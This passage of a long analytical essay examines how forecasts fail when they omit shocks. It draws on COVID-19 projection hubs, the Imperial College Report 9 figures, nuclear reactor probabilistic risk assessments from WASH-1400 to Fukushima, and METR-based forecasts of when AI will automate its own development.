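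In these favourable conditions, the Hub's combined 95% ranges contained the reported number about 79% of the time. Howerton and colleagues describe this as near the target, which seems lenient, because the reported number fell outside the range about one time in five instead of one in twenty. But the 95% range from a typical individual team's model contained the reported number only about 40% of the time. The combined projection also ranked among the best three in 39 of 42 comparisons (one for each outcome in each round) and came first in 19.

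Combining models helped because the teams were overconfident in different ways, but it could not correct an omission they all shared. Every team received the same scenarios, so if those scenarios included no new variant, the averaged projection also left it out.

The projections were generally less accurate after an unanticipated variant took over. Howerton and colleagues compared the combined projections' average error with and without the weeks after a takeover. Leaving those weeks out reduced the error or made no difference in 64 of 84 comparisons, and the pattern was similar for how often the projected ranges contained the real number. Some of the improvement may have come from excluding the most distant weeks, which are harder to project anyway.

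In the other 20 comparisons, including the weeks after the assumption failed improved the average score. In 18 of the 42 comparisons of outcomes and rounds, the scenario closest to reality didn't produce the most accurate projection. Howerton and colleagues concede that the Hub was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons. Two errors can cancel out, for example if a model underestimates both how fast a variant spreads and how many people stay at home. A projection that matches events is therefore only weak evidence that its assumptions held.

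### Including the variant was sometimes not enough

Two rounds in the summer of 2021 did include Delta, and most later estimates of how easily it spread fell within the range they assumed. The Hub still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, and its projections were less accurate than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of them among the listed assumptions: protection from vaccines faded unexpectedly quickly, Delta differed from earlier variants in severity and in the time between one infection and the next, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

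The Omicron rounds that winter went much better. Modellers had early data from South Africa, behaviour stayed fairly stable, and the projections covered only about three months. But knowing a variant's main characteristics didn't always help. In the spring of 2022, the Hub's assumptions about how long immunity lasts agreed with later research, but its projections were still poor. Some models gave very different results depending on how immunity declined, even when its average duration stayed the same.

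That round also gives an idea of how much a listed shock can matter compared with other sources of uncertainty. With slowly fading immunity and no new variant, the Hub projected 95,800 deaths over a year, with a 95% range of 9,000 to 324,000. With quickly fading immunity and a new variant, it projected 211,000, with a range of 52,000 to 466,000. The central estimate more than doubled, but the two ranges mostly overlapped.

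Omitting new variants may have distorted comparisons between policies less. In July 2022, the Hub projected that offering boosters to more people would reduce hospital admissions over the next 50 weeks by more than 15%, with or without a new variant. Its estimate without a new variant was 348,000 fewer admissions, though the 95% range ran from 759,000 fewer to 64,000 more. Projections like these informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages that September. Such comparisons should hold despite an omitted shock if the shock affects both options similarly. But the country could follow only one policy, so nobody could check the projected difference against what happened, and Howerton and colleagues did not try to.

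### Forecasts a few weeks ahead

If a six-month assumption is likely to fail, one remedy is to forecast over a shorter period. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the separate COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts for the next one to four weeks. Its organisers asked for unconditional forecasts. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that most teams nevertheless made assumptions about policies, behaviour and the virus, and that some didn't state them. Only seven of the 28 models evaluated explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

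The short-term forecasts of deaths were good on average. The Forecast Hub's combined 95% ranges contained the reported number of deaths 90% of the time, and the combined forecasts had 39% less error than a baseline that repeated the latest weekly figure. But the models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During some waves, including those in Florida and North Dakota, the ranges contained the reported number less than 80% of the time.

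Case forecasts were less reliable. Reported cases give a few weeks' warning of deaths, but modellers had no equally clear early signal of cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts. Only seven teams beat the simple baseline at the state level. The 95% ranges contained the reported number less than half the time while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC posted its last set of case forecasts in December 2021, and cases in most places fell outside the combined forecast's range at all four horizons.

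A new variant is less likely to take over during a forecast that covers only a few weeks, but these forecasts still fail when a change does occur, which is when hospitals most need them. The Scenario Modeling Hub had the same difficulty. Even in weeks when its assumptions held, its median projection correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which numbers were rising.

Evaluations of other forecasts have found similar problems. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that modellers struggled to time the turning points and tended to predict peaks that were too high, although the real peaks fell within the stated ranges. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that forecasts became less accurate when flu admissions changed rapidly. As admissions rose and peaked in the second winter, only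 one model's 95% ranges contained the real number more than 80% of the time. Its name indicates that it relied on human judgement, but it submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full comparison.

Variants don't explain all these failures, since the models also missed turning points before Alpha arrived. The two hubs differed in whether readers could tell that an assumption had failed. Readers who knew that a scenario assumed no new variant could discard it when Omicron appeared, but readers of a supposedly unconditional forecast had no such warning because many of the assumptions were hidden inside the models.

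### Half a million deaths in Britain

The best-known pandemic projection came before either hub existed. On 16 March 2020, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) estimated that an unmitigated epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. "Unmitigated" meant that governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour voluntarily, a combination the team called unlikely. The estimate left out extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, so it wasn't an upper bound even under its own assumptions.

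The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's paper *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9, was mainly intended to compare policies. One row of its results for Great Britain lists 510,000 deaths with no action, and 94,000, 43,000 and 34,000 under three packages of measures. Governments would switch parts of these packages on and off over two years, depending on the number of patients in intensive care. The UK government wrote on its web page for the paper that the modelling had informed policy in Britain and other countries and "should be viewed in context".

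Britain went into lockdown a week after the report came out. On 25 March Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000 with the restrictions in place. Some commentators took this as a retraction of the projected 510,000 deaths. Ferguson replied the next day that his assessment of the virus had barely changed and that he would still expect deaths on the original scale without the restrictions. The commentators had treated projections for two different policies as successive forecasts of the same outcome.

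Only the lower figure could be tested, and it failed within a month, when deaths in UK hospitals passed 20,000 on 25 April. The 510,000 figure remains untested because its condition never held, so a death toll below 510,000 neither refutes it nor supports the model.

Chen Shen, Nassim Taleb and Yaneer Bar-Yam made a more relevant criticism in March 2020. They argued that Report 9 ignored contact tracing and was therefore wrong to conclude that infections would surge again whenever restrictions ended. This objection applies to the report's comparison of policies as well as to its headline figure, because omitting a policy can make the remaining options look like the only ones. Infections did surge again in Britain, but that doesn't refute the critics, since Britain never had contact tracing as thorough as they had in mind.

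Other critics attacked the quality of the computer code. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released the files needed to reproduce the report's tables in *CovidSim Report 9*, along with a certificate from an independent code-checking scheme. This answers the charge that nobody could reproduce the numbers, but reproducing them doesn't show whether the model left out something important.

The assumption about behaviour mattered again when researchers used a similar baseline to estimate the effect of lockdowns. In June 2020, a team at Imperial estimated that 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May without measures such as business closures and stay-at-home orders. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reported this as 3.1 million lives saved by lockdown, including 470,000 in the UK. Crediting lockdown with the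 whole difference is right only if people would otherwise have carried on as normal while the death toll rose. Voluntary caution is a reaction in the sense used earlier, and there is evidence that it was large. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring areas of the United States under different rules in 2020. Customer visits to businesses fell by about 60 percentage points, and they attributed only about seven of those to legal orders. They measured visits rather than infections, and American consumers may differ from European ones, but lockdowns probably saved fewer lives than the Imperial team estimated.

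### How the condition gets lost

People could easily drop Report 9's condition by repeating the number without the words around it. Even a condition stated in the first paragraph can have little effect. Penn State's *When will the pandemic end?*, a press release of 27 September 2021, announced the Scenario Modeling Hub's latest results. According to its subheading, models projected a decrease in cases through March 2022. The opening paragraph suggested that the worst might be over, "barring the emergence of any new variants or major changes in behavior".

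Katriona Shea, one of the Hub's coordinators, said that in the "most likely scenario", young children could get vaccinated and no highly infectious variant emerged. Daily infections could then fall from about 140,000 to about 9,000 by March, with no winter surge. Later in the release, she said that the projections were not forecasts and that the team was thinking about "what-ifs, not what is most likely". These statements are hard to reconcile. The teams had used their models to calculate what would follow from each scenario, but not how likely each scenario was. Calling one scenario the most likely presented a conditional projection as something close to a forecast.

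On 22 December, less than three months later, the Hub's scientists warned that the country must prepare for an unprecedented wave of cases. They added that many of the worst outcomes might not happen if people used masks, boosters and distancing. This time they said in advance that people's response to the projections could make the projections wrong.

English modellers had similar trouble with their projections for the government's plan to lift restrictions in 2021. According to *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, models were only one part of the advice to ministers but one of the few the public could see, which made them an easy target for opponents of the policy. The paper recommends telling readers that such results are plausible scenarios, not detailed forecasts.

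That is sensible advice, but the Penn State release contained such a warning. It might have helped more to say how likely it was that no new variant would take over. Alpha and Delta had both done so in the nearly nine months before the September projections came out. At that rate, the chance of going another six months without a takeover was about one in four. This would have been a crude adjustment made outside the model, based on two events, but readers could have used it to judge how much to rely on a projection that assumed no new variant until March.

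## Reactor accident estimates and the accidents nobody listed

Severe reactor accidents are so rare that nuclear engineers may wait decades to learn whether their estimates were right, whereas epidemic modellers could see within months that a new variant had overtaken their projections. When American engineers began calculating the chance of a core melt in 1972, none of the country's large commercial water-cooled reactors had suffered one, so they had to build up the probability from the failures of pumps, valves and people. Since then, accidents in Pennsylvania, Ukraine and Japan have destroyed five cores, enough for a rough comparison between the calculations and experience.

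### Adding up the ways to melt a core

After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in its fuel keeps producing heat. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel eventually melts. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating how often this will happen.

Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A path through the tree is called an accident sequence.

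Whole safety systems fail too rarely to have much of a record, so analysts estimate their reliability with fault trees. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and works backwards to the failures of its parts. An "and" joins parts that must all fail, and an "or" joins parts of which any one is enough. The analysts then multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in a melted core, and add up the paths:

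core melt frequency = sum over listed sequences of (frequency of the initiating event × probability of each later failure, given the earlier ones)

Murray and colleagues' model of AI-assisted cyberattacks multiplies probabilities along a chain in much the same way.

Take an invented reactor that loses power from the grid once every ten years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 0.04% of the time. There is also a 0.06% chance that contaminated fuel stops both of them, so the chance of losing backup power is about 0.1%. The event tree has two branches that can end in a core melt:

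- Backup power works, but the cooling pumps fail, which has a chance of 0.01%. The frequency is 0.1 × 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 100,000 per year.
- Backup power fails, and workers do not restore electricity in time, which has a chance of 20%. The frequency is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000 per year.

Together they give 3 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 33,000. The contaminated fuel is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts meant to back each other up. An analyst who forgot it would get a total 40% lower.

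Suppose the analysts have overlooked a flood that would cut the grid connection and drown the generators and pumps. It comes once in 5,000 years and melts the core half the time, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a meltdown. The true total is 13 in 100,000, more than four times the calculated figure. Better data on the generators would not reveal the mistake, because every number in the original calculation could be right.

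As with the AI risk models discussed earlier, the sum is a lower bound only if the rest of the model is correct. Analysts also overestimate how likely some accident sequences are, for instance by ignoring operators' ability to improvise, so the calculated total can be too high even when the list is incomplete.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million for each year a reactor operates. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

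Fifteen years later, the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a proper calculation. About 60 people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project and published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

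Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, give or take a factor of five. They expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident they calculated had a one-in-a-billion chance per reactor-year and would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards. That death toll is close to Brookhaven's, so the new study mainly added calculated probabilities. Its executive summary compared them with the chances of other dangers, for example by rating 100 reactors about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite.

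The team also wrote that there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had overlooked one that would change the overall risk significantly. They argued that a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and that they understood how fuel melts.

This argument is reasonable for choosing which physical processes to study, but weaker for estimating how often accidents happen. A flood and a faulty valve can both stop the cooling water, and someone who fully understands what happens next may still not have thought of the flood.

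### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group of outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that the error ranges were "greatly understated".

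Some of their reasons were statistical. The team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. In places it had derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. It had also increased the probability of each size of radioactive release by adding 10% of the probabilities of the neighbouring sizes. Lewis and colleagues called this procedure "plain wrong", even though it raised the estimated risk. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the team had concluded, and they thought the team had treated common-cause failures inadequately.

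Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

Understating the uncertainty also understates the average frequency, and so the number of accidents to expect, even if the median is right. The study reported medians, and Lewis and colleagues noted that some readers mistook them for averages. Suppose the true frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 4,000. The median is 1 in 20,000, but the average is about 1 in 9,700, because the highest value contributes most of the total. If the uncertainty is a factor of 20 instead of five, the median stays the same and the average rises to about 1 in 2,850.

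The reviewers accepted that no list of accident sequences could be mathematically complete. In practice, analysts needed to show with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk. Since the study's publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled the estimated risk. Some reviewers concluded that unlisted sequences might raise the total by a small factor at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

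A possible exception had already occurred in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned through cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling. Operators kept the core covered using pumps that were not part of the emergency system. Fault trees treat events as either happening or not, so they are poorly suited to fires, which vary in size and duration. Analysts also had no good way to give the operators credit for their improvisation. The accident therefore gave reasons to think the calculated risk was either too low or too high.

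Despite all this, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC use the method more widely, mainly to decide which weaknesses deserved attention. For example, Rasmussen's team had found that a check valve problem contributed most to the chance of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor they examined. By the time of the review, operators had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors. This response to the model made the reactors safer, which also put the original estimate out of date. The fix was worthwhile whether the total chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

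The NRC disavowed the executive summary in January 1979. According to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC also said it no longer considered the study's numerical estimate of overall risk reliable.

The study's defenders thought the reviewers had been too harsh, but even they conceded that it might have claimed too much precision. In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, analysts argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and could not be more than four times too low, but that its error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper, reports a milder conclusion from the electricity industry's research institute, that the ranges were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly".

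### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity got out.

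Rasmussen's team had already concluded that small leaks, operator errors and transients (disturbances that require a shutdown) contributed substantially to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The NRC concludes in its short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), that a major reactor accident rescued the study.

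That defence is sound but limited. The study had identified the right kinds of accident, and regulators who had followed its ranking would have paid more attention to them. But "operator error" is such a broad category that it is easy to claim afterwards that an accident fits it. Someone could list it without foreseeing that trained operators would turn down a working emergency system because they had misunderstood their instruments.

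The accident also came rather early if the study's headline figure was right. Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors by 1978. The chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 1.5% at the headline rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 7% at 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range. One early accident isn't enough to show which rate is right, but it makes it hard to believe the claim that the study was 12 times too pessimistic.

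### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors lost cooling, and their cores melted.

A tsunami on the coast of Japan is a known kind of event, even if it comes as a shock. Engineers working for the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres might reach the site, but the company had not built defences against one. Japanese risk studies at the time mostly dealt with faults inside the plant. The accident resembled the invented example above, in which a flood disables equipment that analysts had treated as separate safeguards.

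So neither accident was unimaginable. At Three Mile Island, regulators had neglected a kind of accident that the analysts had listed. At Fukushima, people knew about the hazard but had left it out of the calculations or given it too little weight. This is more encouraging than if disasters came mainly from things nobody could have thought of, since organisations can act on known hazards. But it also means a modeller cannot excuse an omission just by calling the event unpredictable.

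### Three accidents or five cores

Comparing the calculated frequencies with experience requires knowing how long reactors have operated. GRS, a German organisation for nuclear safety research, reports 415 reactors in operation with an average age of about 32 years, which makes roughly 13,300 reactor-years. The IAEA (2026), the United Nations' nuclear agency, listed 417 reactors in July. Closed reactors, including all five that lost their cores, probably bring the total to about 20,000 reactor-years.

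A common regulatory benchmark for existing reactors is one severely damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce two. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k of them follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

The chance of three or more events is 32%, found by subtracting the combined chances of zero, one and two events from 1. The same method gives about a 5% chance of five or more. The record contains three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) but five damaged cores. Three accidents are unsurprising under the benchmark, but counting the five cores instead comes close to rejecting it.

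| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Events expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 5 | 88% | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |

Counting accidents is better for this test because the three cores at Fukushima did not melt independently. The same wave knocked out power to all three reactors, and explosions at one hampered work on the others. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting per year and the three are independent, the chance that all three melt in the same year is 1 in a trillion. If a flood that melts all three comes once in 1,000 years, that chance is 1 in 1,000.

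An estimate of how much damage to expect should still count all three damaged cores at Fukushima, since each released radioactivity and needs cleaning up. But it is a mistake to treat them as three separate pieces of evidence about how often accidents begin.

Other choices also affect the count. Some fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, and at two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Including these three accidents brings the total to six, and the chance of six or more at the benchmark rate is less than 2%. But the benchmark is for severe core damage, and these three accidents damaged only a small part of the core.

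The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 had a Soviet design quite unlike the American reactors that Rasmussen's team studied. The team also warned against multiplying its figure by the number of reactors expected in the year 2000, because later designs would differ and operators would learn from experience. A single worldwide average accident rate doesn't account for either difference. Using one means assuming that the rate stays constant over time, although accidents have prompted changes in equipment and training.

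Even without these complications, three accidents are too few to measure the rate well. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 reactor-years. That range includes both the 1975 estimate and a rate eight times higher. The accident record therefore rules out very low estimates of the average rate, but it cannot show that a particular plant's model is complete.

### Preparing for what the model leaves out

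The NRC guidance mentioned earlier, which separates known from unknown omissions, calls this problem completeness uncertainty (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*). A plant may have no earthquake model, for example, or its analysts may have left out the effects of ageing equipment because experts do not agree on how to calculate them.

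A plant's owner can deal with a known omission like these by adding the missing part to the model or narrowing the request, instead of relying on a pessimistic case. If the model does not cover fires, the owner can limit a proposed change to equipment that has no role in fighting or surviving one. The fire risk remains unknown, but the change does not affect it. Narrowing the request is often easier than estimating the missing number.

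The guidance combines three principles to deal with unknown omissions. Safety margins let equipment withstand more than engineers expect it to face, defence in depth provides several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster, and monitoring tracks how the plant performs after a change.

Safety margins and barriers can protect against accidents whose causes engineers did not foresee. A strong containment building can hold in radioactive gas whether the core melted because of a stuck valve or a sabotaged pump. The one at Three Mile Island did so after a sequence of errors that the operators had not been trained for.

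A safety margin protects only against the kind of stress it covers. Extra strength against pressure, for example, does not prevent flooding. Layers of protection can also fail together, as they did at Fukushima, where the loss of electricity disabled several at once. There is also no formula for how much margin is enough against a hazard of unknown size. Engineers still have to use judgement, but they can do so without claiming to know the probability of something they have not thought of.

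Monitoring works best for small, frequent failures. When the NRC allows a plant to relax its special requirements for certain equipment, there is no agreed model of how much less reliable that equipment will become. The owner assumes that it will fail more often by some factor, shows that the effect on risk would be small, and then checks that the actual increase is no larger than assumed. Plants can learn from pump failures long before one contributes to an accident, but they can't manage the frequency of core melts by waiting for them to happen.

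### How much the total still counts

In principle, then, the calculated risk is one consideration among several, and it is mainly useful for showing where a plant is weak. Critics think regulators still give too much weight to the absolute figures. WISE International objects that people still use the Rasmussen report even though the NRC stopped vouching for its overall estimate. Such numbers also influence day-to-day decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that plant risk studies can help evaluate how much a problem such as a broken emergency pump matters.

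The NRC's procedure partly supports the critics. According to Drouin and colleagues, staff begin their review of a proposal by comparing its calculated risk with numerical guidelines. They generally demand more justification when the result is near or above the limit than when it is well below. They compare the average value with the guideline first, and look more closely at the spread mainly when the average is near the limit.

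This is a sensible way to allocate effort if the model's errors are small. But an important omission lowers the calculated risk. The invented reactor's total risk is 3 in 100,000 without the flood and 13 in 100,000 with it. If the limit is 10 in 100,000, leaving out the flood makes a plant that exceeds the limit appear well below it, so the plant would probably face fewer questions.

As a partial safeguard against this, the staff check separately whether the model covers the hazards that matter for the decision, and they can reject a proposal if the owner has not justified leaving one out. This check should catch a missing flood study, because floods are a familiar hazard, but it cannot catch a hazard that neither the owner nor the NRC has thought of.

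## Forecasts of when AI will automate its own development

Nuclear engineers can compare their estimates with some 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Forecasters of when AI will take over its own development have no such record, because no company has yet handed over the whole job. A common approach is to measure how quickly AI systems are improving and extend the trend until it reaches a level that seems high enough. But the trend would not reflect a war over the factories that make AI chips, or a decision to slow down, until after the event. Two of the leading AI companies decided to slow down in 2026.

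### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Several forecasts start from a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the easiest, picking out a particular kind of file from four names, takes a person about three seconds. A hard one, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems.

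For each AI system, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task. It is equivalent to this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

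The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3 model, released in April 2025. Across the leading models in between, the horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

Kwa and colleagues then estimated when the horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours. Getting there from 110 minutes takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each. Counting from o3's release, that gives the end of 2028. Their central estimate was somewhat later, mid-2029, because o3 was above the long-run trend. In their discussion, the 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, but their introduction extends the upper end to mid-2031.

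Kwa and colleagues calculated this interval by randomly varying their data and some of their methods and recalculating the date thousands of times. The interval reflects how much the date depends on which tasks and models METR happened to test. It leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. They state that these omissions account for most of their uncertainty, so the interval is much too narrow to use as an unconditional forecast.

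In one of METR's smaller experiments on real work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor a month might therefore take a maintainer a few days. At 207 days per doubling, a factor of 5 to 18 corresponds to 1.3 to 2.4 years, so the choice of whose working time to use can matter as much as all the uncertainty included in the stated interval.

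### The trend changed within a year

Kwa and colleagues noticed that models from 2024 and early 2025 were improving faster than earlier ones. If that pace continued, models would be able to do month-long tasks in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it was based on only seven models.

METR's next measurement supported it. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, against 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Other readings of recent data come out nearer four months. Repeating the calculation from o3 with each figure shows how much depends on it:

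| Doubling time | Time for six and a half doublings | Date at which the horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.7 years | End of 2028 |
| About four months | 2.2 years | Mid-2027 |
| 89 days | 1.6 years | November 2026 |

Both faster rates lead to dates outside the original 80% interval. METR can no longer easily check which rate is right. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached that level. The original trend would not have reached 16 hours until about mid-2027.

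The forecast was too late because it left out an improvement in technique. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the most likely cause of the error is that companies began spending far more in 2024 on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from what works. He expects the boost to fade once this kind of training takes up most of the available computing power. Kwa and colleagues had listed better training of this kind among the things that might speed up the trend, but they had no way to estimate when this would happen or how large the effect would be.

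### Turning a trend into a date

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small group that became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In December 2025 the group released a formal model of the same process, the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

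The December version of the model gets to a date in five steps:

1. It starts with METR's horizons and relates them to "effective compute", which means the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards when better software gets more out of the same chips.
2. The forecasters guess how long the horizon must be before an AI qualifies as an automated coder.
3. They decide whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much additional effective compute as the previous one or less. They favour less, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.
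4. They project effective compute into the future. They expect growth in chips and research staff to slow down, while help from AI speeds up the research.
5. The computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges, which gives a probability for each date.

Data determine only some of the values. The forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses, which can move the forecast by years. Kokotajlo's values gave a median of 2029 for the automated coder. When he assumed instead that every doubling was equally hard, the date moved to 2034, but adding a recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. He was also unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed.

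The simulation then continues past the automated coder to AI that chooses its own research directions. The pace after that depends mainly on the feedback ratio, which is the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. The model does not include wars, bans or voluntary pauses.

### Corrections made by judgement

In December 2025, each forecaster published the model's dates alongside an overall forecast that allowed for what the model left out, so readers can see how large the adjustments were.

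Eli Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile (the year by which he thought it was 90% likely to arrive) from 2062 to 2085. This put the median about six and a half years away instead of five, and the 90th percentile about 59 years away instead of 36. His main reason was that the model probably had limitations and mistakes that nobody had found. He also thought a shortage of suitable training data might slow progress more than the model accounted for.

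Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030 and widened the range in both directions. He intuitively expected an earlier date than the model's, but he decided to trust the model more than his intuition and to err on the side of caution.

Lifland had made the same kind of correction before. The model behind *AI 2027* gave him a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone, but he set his own median at 2030. The group later found that the model left out the computing power that experiments require and the tendency of software research to get harder as the easy ideas run out. They also found a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Fixing these problems and updating other values made the forecast date three to five years later. Lifland wrote that he was glad he had allowed for unknown errors.

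The faults that turned up were the kind he had been guarding against, which gives his habit some support. This is a weak test, though, because it compares one forecast with a later model by the same people. The milestone hasn't arrived, and the evidence from 2026 instead favoured an earlier date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. If progress continues at that rate, December 2028 may be closer to the actual date than 2030.

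Unknown errors may be more likely to make forecasts too early than too late, because AI research involves more steps than any model includes, and a forgotten step nearly always adds time. Until 2026, for instance, the AI Futures Model did not account for the time it takes to retrain an AI system after someone finds a better method. But an unexpected invention saves time, as the METR trend showed. An adjustment for unknowns should therefore widen the forecast range on both sides, even if it also moves the middle.

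### A war over Taiwan

Lifland's main reasons were technical. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, objects that forecasters were leaving out a much more concrete possibility, a war in Taiwan. Factories there make most advanced AI chips, and China claims the island as its territory. AI forecasters who mention such a war usually assume it would be about AI. The essay argues that China might well attack for other reasons, years before its leaders pay much attention to AI.

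The essay quotes odds from the prediction market Manifold, where traders put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was 72 at the time, so the odds date from between June 2025 and June 2026. The essay's author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. But the odds probably don't include a blockade, which could also cut off the supply of chips.

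The duration of the damage is even less certain. One estimate in the essay is that other companies would catch up with Taiwan's main chipmaker in 20 months. Another is that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The formula for an omitted shock can be used to roughly estimate the effect on a forecast. Suppose a model puts the chance of an automated coder before 2030 at 60% if there is no war, and a war would reduce it to 20%. If the chance of war is 37%, the overall chance is 0.63 × 60% + 0.37 × 20%, or about 45%. This somewhat overstates the effect, since a war that began in late 2029 would hardly matter for that deadline, but even a ten-point error would be worth mentioning.

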